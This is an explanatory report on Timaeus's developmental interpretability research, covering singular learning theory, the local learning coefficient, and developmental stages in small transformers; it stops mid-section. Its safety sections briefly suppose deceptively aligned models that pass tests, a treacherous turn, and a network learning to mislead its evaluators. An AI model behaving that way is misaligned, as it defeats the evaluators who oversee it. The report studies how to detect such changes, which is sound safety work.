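# Stan van Wingerden on studying training phases for AI safety

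## Who van Wingerden is and what a training phase is

Stan van Wingerden is a co-founder of Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of mathematical statistics to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Since 2023, he and various co-authors have argued that neural networks acquire their internal organisation in distinct phases of training, and that detecting the transitions between phases might make it possible to catch dangerous capabilities or values as they form. Their approach, which they call developmental interpretability, follows a network through training to study how its parts form, whereas most interpretability research examines a finished network to see how it works.

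*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, July 2023) set out the research agenda, with Daniel Murfet and van Wingerden as the third and fourth signatories. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, October 2023) presented the organisation that would pursue it. The announcement credits Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, with establishing the agenda. Van Wingerden, who has a master's degree in theoretical physics and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, ran operations and finances on Timaeus's three-person core team. Timaeus still listed van Wingerden as director of operations and finances in an early 2025 advertisement for researchers, but as director of engineering in another advertisement later that year. In June 2026 van Wingerden joined the founding team of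 Resolution, a larger nonprofit that brings together people from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute.

Nearly all of this public record is joint work. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) wrote *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an explainer of the group's main measuring tool. Van Wingerden is third of five authors on *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) and fourth of five on *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025). Because readers can seldom tell who contributed which idea to a joint paper, this report attributes its claims to everyone who signed it, and attributes to Murfet or Hoogland alone anything either said alone. Murfet, Edmund Lau and others, mostly at Melbourne, wrote the two papers that supply most of the mathematics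 below, and van Wingerden did not co-write either.

### How structure appears during training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the procedure that sets them. A language model's training examples are stretches of text. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss measures how poorly those probabilities fit the token that came next. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples to calculate a slight change to the parameters that would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats with another batch. Engineers periodically save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, and a series of checkpoints lets a researcher examine the network as it was earlier in training.

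Nobody designs the structure, or internal organisation, of a trained network. It comes out of all those small adjustments. The induction head is one of the best-documented cases of structure appearing at an identifiable moment. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed it through the training of 34 transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat".

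This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies some information about each token into the next position. The second, the induction head proper, uses that information to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and raises its probability. Because this works for any tokens, Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised facts about language don't help.

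Single-layer transformers never formed induction heads, but deeper ones formed them abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which for large models is the first 1 or 2 per cent of the run. In-context learning, the ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones, jumped in the same window. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. The gap rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) to about 0.4 and stayed there. The loss curve flattens steadily except for a small bump in that window.

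Coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause, and Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for their large models, so they also ran experiments that altered the models. A small change to the architecture, which lets one layer do what normally takes two, produced in-context learning in one-layer models and made it appear earlier in deeper ones. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models the evidence remained correlational. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) later studied a simplified version of the task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, and that only three directions in parameter space accounted for the emergence.

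### Complexity as volume

Induction heads leave a bump in the loss when they form, but much else that forms inside a network may not. Networks can also reach the same loss either by memorising the data or by finding a general rule. Hoogland and van Wingerden point out that comparing parameters directly is no better, because very different parameters can produce the same function. Instead of comparing losses or parameters, they recommend using a number from singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed with students and collaborators over about two decades.

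A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters and revises those probabilities as data come in. The revised distribution is called the posterior. In a regular model, such as ordinary linear regression, any change to the parameters changes the function, and the posterior narrows steadily around one best setting. Neural networks are singular, meaning that some changes to the parameters leave the function unchanged. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it gives the same output. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet called such symmetries boring because they come with the architecture, whereas the interesting freedom differs from solution to solution.

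The learning coefficient, λ, measures that freedom. Around a point where the loss is at a minimum, some volume of parameter space has a loss within a small tolerance ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact law, which can include an extra logarithmic factor, and defines the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is λ around one point in parameter space.

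For a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. The loss near the minimum is then quadratic, so the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum lie within a distance of about √ε, and the volume of a d-dimensional ball of that radius is proportional to ε^(d/2). Singular models can have a much smaller λ. A loss of w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1 at the origin, whereas w₁²w₂⁴, also with two parameters, has λ = 1/4. If ε shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the first volume also shrinks by a factor of 10,000, but the second shrinks only by a factor of 10. A low λ means that many nearby settings are almost equally good, so it takes less information to specify one of them. Each halving of ε requires about λ extra bits. A solution with a lower LLC is simpler only in this sense.

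For neural networks, Hoogland and van Wingerden reject the older practice of measuring the curvature at a minimum and treating flat minima as simple. Where the curvature is zero in many directions, the volume depends on higher-order terms that a curvature measurement leaves out, so two minima with identical curvature can have quite different values of λ.

The coefficient matters for learning because of Watanabe's free energy formula:

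F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of data points, L is the loss of the best solution in some region of parameter space, and F is the region's free energy. Free energy is the negative logarithm of the region's share of the posterior, up to a constant common to all regions, so lower free energy means a larger share. The first term penalises poor fit and the second penalises complexity. If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower λ has the larger share. *Patterning* (2026) uses the formula this way to determine which of several equally accurate algorithms Bayesian learning would select.

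Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large language model, so the researchers estimate it. Lau and colleagues start from the trained parameters and change them step by step. Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch, with random noise added and a gentle pull back towards the starting point. They average the loss over these steps, subtract the loss at the start, and multiply by n/log n. If moving the parameters hardly raises the loss, the estimate is low. Each sample takes about as much computation as one step of training, which makes the method feasible for big networks.

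Lau and colleagues checked LLC estimates in deep linear networks, simplified networks for which theorists have derived the true value, and the estimates stayed accurate in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Murfet had said he expected this sort of sampling to fail at scale. Real language models have no known true value to compare with. Hoogland and van Wingerden warn that the estimate depends on the sampler's settings and sometimes comes out negative, which is impossible for the real quantity, and they mainly want it to rank models in the right order. Murfet likewise trusts changes in the LLC during training more than its absolute size. Urdshals and colleagues provided some outside support by comparing estimated LLCs with how far a model can be compressed before its loss rises by a fixed amount. In the Pythia family of language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, checkpoints with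 a higher LLC tended to be harder to compress, and for one compression method the relation was close to linear over much of training.

### Two kinds of transition

The two terms of the free energy formula grow at different rates, which can cause a sudden change. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A and a λ higher by 5. Relative to A, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 0.01 × n, and its greater complexity raises it by 5 × log n. With 1,000 data points, the decrease is 10 and the increase is 34.5, so the posterior is almost entirely on A. With 10,000, the decrease is 100 and the increase is 46, so the posterior is almost entirely on B. The two effects are equal near n = 4,170. The switch is quick because shares of the posterior depend exponentially on free energy. The odds are about 77 to 1 for A at 3,670 data points and about 86 to 1 for B at 4,670.

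A phase here is a region of parameter space around one kind of solution. In a Bayesian phase transition, most of the posterior suddenly moves from one phase to another as the amount of data grows. Hoogland and van Wingerden picture the loss as a landscape where water covers all the acceptable solutions, and the water level falls as data increase. A broad, shallow basin holds most of the water until the level reaches its floor, and then it empties all at once.

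Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found a real case in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their network must compress six features into two dimensions, and its good solutions arrange the features as the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and a λ of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon's λ is higher because it pins down three more parameters, each of which adds 0.5. The free energy formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 data points, and when Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700. This agreement was not guaranteed, since the formula is strictly valid only as n goes to infinity.

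Unlike Bayesian learning, SGD produces a single path through parameter space instead of a posterior, and time is measured in training steps instead of data points. Chen and colleagues define a dynamical transition as the path staying near one critical point of the loss (where the slope is zero, often visible as a plateau in the loss curve) and later moving near another, without coming near a third in between. A training phase is the period the path spends under the influence of one such point. In the toy network, they saw what they call opposing staircases, where each drop in the loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC. Training, like Bayesian learning, went from simple and inaccurate solutions to complex and accurate ones.

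Despite that resemblance, Chen and colleagues state that neither kind of transition need imply the other. They never saw the switch from pentagon to hexagon during SGD, even though it occurs in the posterior; the two regions may be too far apart, or separated by a barrier that small steps rarely cross. They propose a one-way link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which every dynamical transition has a Bayesian one between the same two phases. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they observed in training and was inconclusive for two.

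Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden had acknowledged this gap in their July 2023 agenda, where they called the two kinds of transition different a priori. They conjectured that most of what deep learning researchers call phase transitions are nonetheless genuine ones in the sense of SLT, because the geometry of the loss shapes both kinds. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy later reviewed the agenda and counted the relation between ideal Bayesian inference and SGD among the theory's missing pieces. For induction heads, the link is uncertain. Olsson and colleagues saw a dynamical change in checkpoints from individual training runs, but a matching jump in the posterior can't be tested for directly, as Murfet doubts that anyone will ever have an accurate picture of the posterior of a network that size. The available evidence is indirect and consists of sharp changes in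 the estimated LLC from one checkpoint to the next.

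## 2023: the case for catching sudden changes

The safety case for developmental interpretability first appeared in three posts that van Wingerden co-signed on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers often publish. Hoogland and colleagues published the research agenda on 12 July 2023, shortly after the first conference on SLT and alignment. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* and the announcement of Timaeus followed in October. The new organisation then had a $142,000 grant to start testing the idea.

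The aim was practical. Hoogland (2023), in *Developmental Interpretability*, described it as building tools for "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing" the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. For such tools to work, four things have to be true:

1. Much of a network's important structure forms in transitions.
2. Quantities from SLT, such as the LLC, reveal transitions that the loss hides.
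3. Researchers can work out what a transition has produced, and so whether it is dangerous.
4. Developers can then do something about it, by changing the training or stopping it.

Together the posts rely on all four claims, though no single post sets out the argument this way. In 2023 the last two claims had the least support.

### How much of the danger comes suddenly

Hoogland and colleagues start from a point familiar in program verification, the field that proves software correct, which is that checking a system's inputs and outputs generally can't establish that it does what its makers think. Alignment proposals therefore tend to depend on seeing inside the network, for example to check whether it obscures an answer it has computed, or whether it can distinguish training from deployment. If structure forms in transitions, evaluators and interpretability researchers could detect a transition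 to learn when to look, and trace it to a subset of the parameters to learn where. Safety work would then take less effort, even if nobody ever stopped a training run.

In October, Hoogland and van Wingerden made a much stronger claim. They wrote that "most of the risk is contained in sudden, undesired changes". These could be changes to values and capabilities during training, or to behaviour in context, meaning while a model responds to an input. Their example from training is the sharp left turn, a hypothetical leap in capabilities that a system's alignment doesn't keep up with. Their example in context is the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it has an opportunity not to. They gave no argument that such changes contain most of the risk. LLC measurements across checkpoints would miss a treacherous turn while it was happening, because a model's parameters don't change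 as it responds. At best, measurements during training could show the disposition forming.

A commenter asked why dangerous capabilities should arrive suddenly, and brought up grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later gets new examples right. Test performance jumps, but the part of the network that generalises may have been growing continuously. In a reply written on its behalf, the group conceded that it did not expect every dangerous capability to arrive in a transition. It argued that those that do are more dangerous because nobody can anticipate them, so they seemed the most important place to start. That is a sensible reason to prioritise them, but most of the risk could still lie elsewhere. The group added that part of a network can grow steadily even though its effect on the whole computation does not, and offered induction heads as a more typical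 case than grokking.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought that Hoogland and colleagues had undersold their case. Their working hypothesis was that not everything in a network emerges in transitions, but enough does to make transitions a valid way to organise interpretability. By Wentworth's reasoning, even a handful of transitions would justify the work. Change is slow between transitions, so observers can extrapolate where behaviour is heading and prepare. Extrapolation fails at a transition, which is why safety researchers need to detect them. The weak point is the assumption that slow changes are visible from outside, since a tendency to deceive evaluators could strengthen gradually without showing in the behaviour they extrapolate from.

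### How common transitions are

Hoogland and colleagues had some reasons to expect that transitions would be worth studying. Researchers had already reported several, in induction heads and in how AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, acquired chess concepts. Transitions might also be universal. Biology is possible because every mouse, though unique, has organs that fit together in the same way and do the same jobs. If different networks likewise form the same structures, what researchers learn from a transition in one network should apply to others.

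They also listed the simplest ways the agenda could fail, under the name "Axes of Failure". Transitions might be too rare. Induction heads form through one, but almost everything else might develop gradually. Transitions might be too frequent, happening almost constantly somewhere in the network, with no good way to pick out the ones that matter. They might be too large, each forcing researchers to reinterpret the whole model. Or the structures they produce might be too isolated from one another for researchers to piece together an understanding of the finished network.

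Hoogland and colleagues responded to the worry about size by citing evidence that learning is local. Networks can reach excellent performance even when training is confined to a space of very few dimensions, and classifiers with k categories tend to learn within a slowly changing space of about k dimensions. This is encouraging but not quite what the agenda needs, because a single direction in parameter space can involve every parameter, so a change along few directions can still affect many components.

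The founders of Timaeus had less evidence about how common transitions are. In announcing the organisation, they said the strongest critique they knew of was that transitions exist, but it was not yet clear how common they are or whether they make a good target for alignment. They considered developmental interpretability a good investment if many important structures form in transitions, and called finding out whether they do an immediate and top priority. The July plan was to spend six months on sanity checks, building up a library of transitions and analysing each with existing tools, before developing new tools.

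In a later review of the agenda, Vanessa Kosoy raised a separate doubt about whether transitions should be its central object. SLT might explain how networks generalise to new data whether or not they learn in transitions. Kosoy would have put explaining generalisation first, because an alignment method is limited by how well its results generalise.

### Changes that the loss hides

In July, Hoogland and colleagues described transitions as easy to find. In October, Hoogland and van Wingerden expected them to be common in larger models but "hidden". When a commenter asked what this meant, the answer was that the loss is like an average over many thousands of subtasks, so a new circuit that matters for one of them may barely change the loss. If a circuit lowers the loss on one subtask in 10,000 by one nat, the average falls by only 0.0001 nats, which is easily lost in the usual variation between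 batches.

The LLC would have to detect changes that the average loss misses, and there is no guarantee that it will. It is also a single number for the whole network, and it is estimated from that same average loss. The clearest published example in October 2023 came from deep linear networks, where sudden jumps in the loss coincide with sudden increases in the learning coefficient, so the loss alone already reveals the transition. The evidence for transitions that don't show up in the loss was preliminary. Hoogland said in the comments that, in early work on small transformers trained to do linear regression, the LLC seemed to reveal transitions where the loss could not. Looking back in February 2024, Timaeus listed among its main uncertainties whether SLT's central quantities could be estimated at sufficient scale and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models.

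Even a change that is obvious in the loss may not be a phase transition in the theory's sense. A commenter on the Timaeus announcement asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur in training networks beyond toy scale. Many loss curves are S-shaped (flat, then steep, then flat again), but a simpler mechanism can produce that shape. Suppose a task needs two components, of strengths a and b, and the loss is (1 − ab)². The gradient for a is proportional to b and vice versa, so both improve slowly while they are near zero. As each grows, it speeds up the other, and the loss drops steeply before levelling off. The commenter suspected that induction heads produce S-shaped curves in roughly this way, without a switch between minima of any kind of energy.

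Murfet agreed that Bayesian and dynamical transitions are different, but said that one can look for a Bayesian transition behind a dynamical one by comparing the LLC before and after the change. The later solution has the lower loss. If its LLC is higher, the free energy formula implies that the posterior switches to it at some amount of data. If its LLC is lower, it is better on both measures, so there is no switch to find. Murfet said that the existence of Bayesian phase transitions in non-toy networks "is not established yet", but was reasonably confident that they exist. The commenter accepted that the simple two-component cases are dynamical transitions, and asked people who write about phase transitions to say whether they mean an S-shaped curve or something more precise.

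Murfet's comparison means little without separate evidence that the network moved between two distinct solutions. The group had seen the LLC rise progressively from about zero during training in a wide range of models, so almost any later checkpoint will have a lower loss and a higher LLC than an earlier one, whether the change between them was sudden or gradual.

The "before" value is also hard to measure, because the definition of the LLC assumes a minimum of the loss, and the plateau before a drop is often a saddle point, where the slope is zero but some direction still leads down. The two-component example starts near a saddle point at a = b = 0. When a commenter raised saddle points in October, the reply was that estimates at some of them seem sensible in practice, but that the theory did not yet account for this.

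### Telling a dangerous change from a harmless one

If the LLC jumps between two checkpoints, the network may have learnt some French grammar or learnt to mislead its evaluators, and the size of the jump doesn't show which. Hoogland and van Wingerden present the LLC as an invariant in the mathematical sense. Two models with different LLCs are qualitatively different, but two models with the same LLC may be different too.

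They motivate it with a hard case, in which two models behave identically on a set of tests but one is deceptively aligned, meaning it behaves well only because this serves some other goal. Telling the two apart by behaviour would take an astronomical number of inputs, and some inputs might be unsafe to try. Hoogland explained in the comments that an input might set off a treacherous turn, which nobody should risk with a model that isn't properly sandboxed. Estimating the LLC avoids that problem because it doesn't require finding the input that triggers the bad behaviour. But if the two models' LLCs differed, the numbers alone would not identify the deceptive one.

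Under the July plan, researchers would save checkpoints around each transition and try to sort the parameters into those that describe the change, those that control it and those that are irrelevant. They would then use ordinary mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineer the network's circuits at those checkpoints. The plan narrows the search but relies on existing methods for the hardest part, interpreting what changed.

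Hoogland and colleagues also envisioned a more ambitious version, in which the full sequence of transitions would record how the network was built, and researchers could use that record to work out the "program" the network runs. They compared this to the Curry–Howard correspondence in logic, which identifies certain programs with a record of how to build them from basic rules. They left open what kind of mathematical object forms in a transition, whether circuits or something else.

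Calling a change harmless is also a prediction about how the model will behave on untested inputs, and the theory had gaps here. In another exchange, Murfet said that SLT came close to explaining how models with far more parameters than they seem to need can generalise well at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. The theory ties a lower λ to a lower generalisation error, so answering the second question means explaining why networks trained on natural data have a low λ, which nobody could do. Generalisation error is also an average over data like the training data, so a model could have a low error and still behave dangerously in rare circumstances.

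### What warning a checkpoint could give

Detecting a transition that is under way is much easier than forecasting one. In a comment on the July post, Mikhail Samin asked whether researchers could look at a network and see the algorithm that it will grok later. Samin suspected that pieces of the algorithm build up slowly before they have much effect on performance, so a tool that reacts only once the algorithm works would miss most of the process. Murfet found this reasonable but had no strong opinion. Murfet wrote that training and test performance are lagging indicators, and that in the group's limited experience the learning coefficient seemed to show earlier that a transition was under way. Murfet did not know whether this was early enough to catch structure as it starts to form. This was a claim about earlier detection rather than forecasting, which Hoogland and van Wingerden disclaimed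 outright in October. Describing their image of a sinking sea, they wrote, "We don't know where or when the next transition will take place."

Using the free energy formula to calculate when the posterior will switch from one solution to another requires the loss and λ of both. Chen and colleagues could predict the switch from pentagon to hexagon because they already knew both shapes. An LLC measured at a checkpoint describes only the surroundings of the current parameters, and the solution that training will reach next may be far from them.

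The analogy with physics also gives little reason to expect advance warning. When Hoogland and colleagues called transitions easy to find, they were thinking of second-order transitions, in which certain measurable quantities diverge at the critical point and so tend to grow as it approaches. Murfet later classed the Bayesian transition as first-order, a jump between two separate states, as in boiling. Such a jump can happen without that build-up. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) still relied on toy settings to test a hypothesis about the rate of transitions.

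How early a sudden change can be detected depends mostly on how far apart the checkpoints are. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied formed over about 2.5 billion tokens. A checkpoint every 500 million tokens would give about five measurements in that window, perhaps enough to notice the change before it was complete. With a checkpoint every 5 billion tokens, the first sign could come after the change had finished. Measuring more often also takes more computation, since each estimate needs many samples.

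One commenter hoped that the LLC could reveal emerging capabilities that no existing benchmark covers, but doubted that suitable checkpoints existed. Capabilities such as step-by-step reasoning in text had appeared somewhere between one model size and another ten times larger, and training all the sizes in between would be very expensive. Hoogland shared the hope and replied that the group was mainly interested in what emerges over the training of a single model, where the main cost of extra checkpoints is storage, which is cheap. The group would still have to train large models itself or collaborate with the laboratories that do.

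Detecting a dangerous change late could still be useful, because the developer can decline to release the model, or go back to the last checkpoint before the change and continue training differently. Hoogland and colleagues' ideal scenario was more ambitious. Developers would intervene to prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities from forming, or abort training when they detected the transition.

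None of the three posts describes how to intervene. To prevent a transition, a developer would have to forecast it, or it would have to be slow enough to interrupt. The developer would also need some idea of what to change, because training again from the earlier checkpoint on similar data might well produce the same result. Aborting a run needs no special technique, but the developer would have to trust the diagnosis enough to abandon an expensive model. If transitions are as frequent as in the second of the "Axes of Failure", even a low rate of false alarms would soon destroy that trust.

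Knowing when and how capabilities form could also help people who want to produce them faster. Samin asked about this in July, and in October the founders of Timaeus acknowledged that progress in SLT or developmental interpretability might accelerate AI capabilities in the medium term. They were seeking advice from other alignment researchers and promised to have institutional arrangements for handling the risk by the end of their first research sprint.

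## 2024: from phase transitions to developmental stages

In July 2023 the group gave itself six months to check whether phase transitions were a sound basis for its agenda. By February 2024 it had results from three small networks, which led it to change its claims. Van Wingerden did not co-write the two papers that report those results, but he shares first authorship with two others on the October 2024 paper that shifted the work from studying whole networks to studying their parts.

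The toy network with the pentagons and hexagons, the simplest of the three, is weaker evidence about SGD than about Bayesian learning, because Chen and colleagues chose starting points that made transitions easy to see. They started one set of runs near a high-loss square arrangement and trained on 1,000 examples, and some of these runs moved to a pentagon. They started another 400 runs from samples of the posterior at 100 data points, and these too lingered at the loss values of known arrangements. SGD can therefore move between the solutions that the theory lists, but the experiment does not establish how often it would do so from an ordinary random start. Chen and colleagues could also compare their results with a catalogue of 18 families of solutions, and nobody can draw up such a catalogue for a language model.

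### Stages in two transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for transitions in the LLC curve itself, without using a catalogue. They trained two transformers. One is a language model with about 3 million parameters, made up of two layers of attention heads, a design that Olsson and colleagues had used to study induction heads. The other has about 50,000 parameters and does linear regression. Each input is a list of pairs (x, y), where y is a linear function of x plus noise, and every list uses a new function. To predict y for the next x, the model has to infer the function from the earlier pairs, so it can only do well by learning in context.

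Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, which took about 200 hours on one GPU for the language model. They then smoothed the curve and marked a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. The periods between boundaries are the developmental stages, and each model had five. They found no significant changes during the last stage of either model, and the table gives the other eight (LM stands for the language model and LR for linear regression).

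| Stage | Training steps | LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Rises | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Rises | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts using position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Previous-token heads start to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Induction heads form and in-context learning appears |
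| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Rises | Makes the best guess that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Rises | Learns to infer the function from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Falls | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the final normalisation layer go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | Falls | The loss of robustness continues and the collapse spreads to earlier layers |

The boundary at step 8,500 of the language model's training is the clearest example of a hidden transition. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in the layer below, and Olsson and colleagues saw the whole circuit appear in one abrupt change. The LLC curve divides that change into two stages, falling as the previous-token heads start to form and rising as the induction heads complete the circuit. The boundary between them is not clearly visible in the loss. The stages overlap somewhat,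 since the previous-token heads keep getting stronger after the boundary.

Even earlier, during LM2, the heads that would later form the circuit began writing to and reading from the same directions in the network's internal state. According to Hoogland and colleagues, this happened before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. This supports Mikhail Samin's suspicion that parts of an algorithm build up before they improve performance much. But Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit, so this is not yet a forecasting method.

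### How solid the stages are

The method would find stages in any curve with turning points, whether or not they meant anything. The reason to take these stages seriously is that separate measurements that don't use the LLC change at about the same times. Near the end of LM1, the language model's predictions came within 0.3 nats of the best possible from the current token alone. Removing information about token positions made almost no difference to the loss until the start of LM2, when it began to increase the loss. Hoogland and colleagues also used sequences of random tokens to test how strongly each attention head attended to the previous token, or to an earlier occurrence of the current one.

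The stages also recurred when they repeated the training with different random starting parameters and a different data order. All five runs of the language model had the first four stages, though the last stage split further in three of them. The regression model had the same five stages in all five runs. Curvature, the older measure of flatness, did not show three of the four boundaries in the regression model. From about step 20,000, it fell while the LLC kept rising.

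The exact boundaries are less certain because they depend on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much the researchers smooth the curve, and how flat it must be to count as a plateau. The LLC estimates were stable even far from a minimum of the loss, but Hoogland and colleagues could not explain why. Despite the word "Drives" in the paper's title, the experiments show only that changes in the LLC and changes in the model coincide. Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal connection to future work.

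### "Not necessarily fast"

Timaeus presented these results in its first progress update, *Timaeus's First Four Months* (February 2024). It described the hidden transitions as consistent with Bayesian phase transitions but "not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps", and had therefore started calling them developmental stages, as biologists do. Timaeus did not expect all structure to form in such stages, but it now expected that enough important structure does for developmental interpretability to be viable, and said it was substantially more confident in the agenda.

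The new name reflects a large difference in speed. The induction circuit formed between steps 6,500 and 17,000, about a fifth of a 50,000-step run. In the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads had formed within the first 1 or 2 per cent of training. In the regression model, LR3 and LR4 together lasted 280,000 of the 500,000 steps.

This is partly good news for the 2023 safety argument, because slower changes give developers more time to respond. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, they would get about ten measurements while the induction circuit was forming, and could pause training halfway. They would lose some of that time, because a plateau is hard to recognise until the curve has started moving again.

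But it undermines Hoogland and van Wingerden's claim from four months earlier that most of the risk lies in sudden changes. Induction heads were the group's standard example of a sudden change, and here they formed over thousands of steps. John Wentworth's argument for concentrating on transitions is also weaker. It relied on extrapolation failing when change is fast, but anyone tracking the right quantity can extrapolate a change that takes a fifth of training. The February update did not revisit the claim about risk.

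A better argument is that even a slow change can be dangerous if nobody is tracking the right quantity. During LR3 and LR4, for example, the regression model kept improving on typical inputs for hundreds of thousands of steps while it got worse at handling unusually large ones. An evaluator who looked only at average performance would have seen steady progress. The LLC changed direction, which was a reason to investigate, but a fall in the LLC doesn't show that a model has become fragile. Hoogland and colleagues found the fragility by testing the model on unusual inputs.

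These stages also fit the theory less well than the word "consistent" suggests. By Murfet's test, a Bayesian transition can underlie a dynamical one only if the LLC rises, but it falls in LM3, LR3 and LR4. Smaller terms in the free energy formula might still produce such a transition, but Hoogland and colleagues say existing theories of neural network development don't account for these simplifying stages.

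They are also more cautious than Timaeus was about how far the results extend. They call the evidence preliminary, present the two models as case studies, and don't claim that other transformers will develop the same way. They expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to affect the LLC enough to create separate plateaus. A dangerous capability might involve a much smaller part of a much bigger network, so it could easily fail to show up in an LLC for the whole network.

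### Measuring one part of a network

In February, Timaeus had said that the next tools should show where circuits form, what they mean and how they connect, not just when they form. Wang and colleagues took this up in their October 2024 paper, with George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and van Wingerden as joint first authors. They used the same kind of two-layer language model and the same stages, but measured individual attention heads with what they call refined LLCs.

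The ordinary LLC depends on which parameters may vary and on the data used to calculate the loss, and Wang and colleagues change each of these. For a weight-refined LLC, they vary only the weights of one component, such as an attention head. The result measures how much information it takes to specify that component precisely enough to keep the loss low. For a data-refined LLC, they calculate the loss on different text, such as computer code. They can also combine the two to estimate how much information a head holds about the patterns in code.

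The heads' weight-refined curves looked alike early in training and then diverged. Given only these curves, an automatic clustering method sorted the heads into the same types that Wang and colleagues had identified from the heads' behaviour. Besides the previous-token and induction heads, the model had a head that attends to the current token and several multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have other tokens in between, such as an opening and closing bracket. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC at the end of training had generally memorised more multigrams, while those with a lower LLC followed simple rules such as induction.

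This result supports studying networks as they develop, because Wang and colleagues could not confidently sort the heads from their final values alone. It provides less evidence about whether the LLC is needed to sort them. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, an interview with Daniel Filan recorded in October 2024, Hoogland said that several other techniques could probably sort the heads too.

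### Code and the two induction heads

Changing the data gave the group its first direct link between a kind of data and a particular structure. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that induction heads would have a higher LLC on code than on ordinary training text, because code constantly repeats variable names and syntax. They also correctly predicted a lower LLC on code for heads that had memorised multigrams rarely found there.

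The measurement also revealed a difference between the model's two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, which had seemed interchangeable. Their LLCs on ordinary text were almost identical by the end of training, but on code 1:6 had a much higher LLC. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that 1:6 had specialised in patterns common in code. To check, they disabled each head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most. The predictions that worsened most without 1:6 tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

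The check relies on reading examples, so it is only suggestive. It also doesn't show what caused the specialisation. A high LLC on code shows that the head matters for predicting code, but Wang and colleagues say only that code may have influenced the head significantly. Finding the cause would require changing the training data and seeing whether the head developed differently, which is closer to the direction the group took from 2025.

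A data-refined LLC is appealing for safety because it can help show what a change is for. If researchers had a good collection of text involving deception, they could look for heads whose LLC on that text was rising. But this works only for capabilities they already suspect and have suitable data for. Researchers can use the ordinary LLC without guessing the capability first, but it reveals much less about what has changed.

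### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues also used refined LLCs to find a circuit that nobody had described before. A single attention head can predict simple multigrams, even in a one-layer model. More complex ones, such as nested brackets, may require heads in different layers to work together. Two-layer models start to behave differently from one-layer models around LM3, so Wang and colleagues expected any such coordination to begin there. They also suspected it would displace some of what the heads had already learnt.

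To test this, they used a one-layer transformer to generate data containing only the simpler patterns. On this data, the LLC of the first-layer multigram heads began to fall during LM3, while that of the second-layer heads was still rising. This was surprising because these first-layer heads were involved in predicting multigrams throughout training. One explanation was that the heads were losing simple multigrams and starting to pass information to the second layer.

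The other evidence came from established methods:

- At step 8,500, disabling one of the first-layer heads affected a different set of multigrams from the ones it affected at the end of training. By then it mattered for closing brackets, as did a head in the second layer.
- Wang and colleagues then interfered only with what the first-layer multigram heads passed to that second-layer head. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the point in training when they expected the change of role. By the end of training, it had little effect on brackets without nesting.
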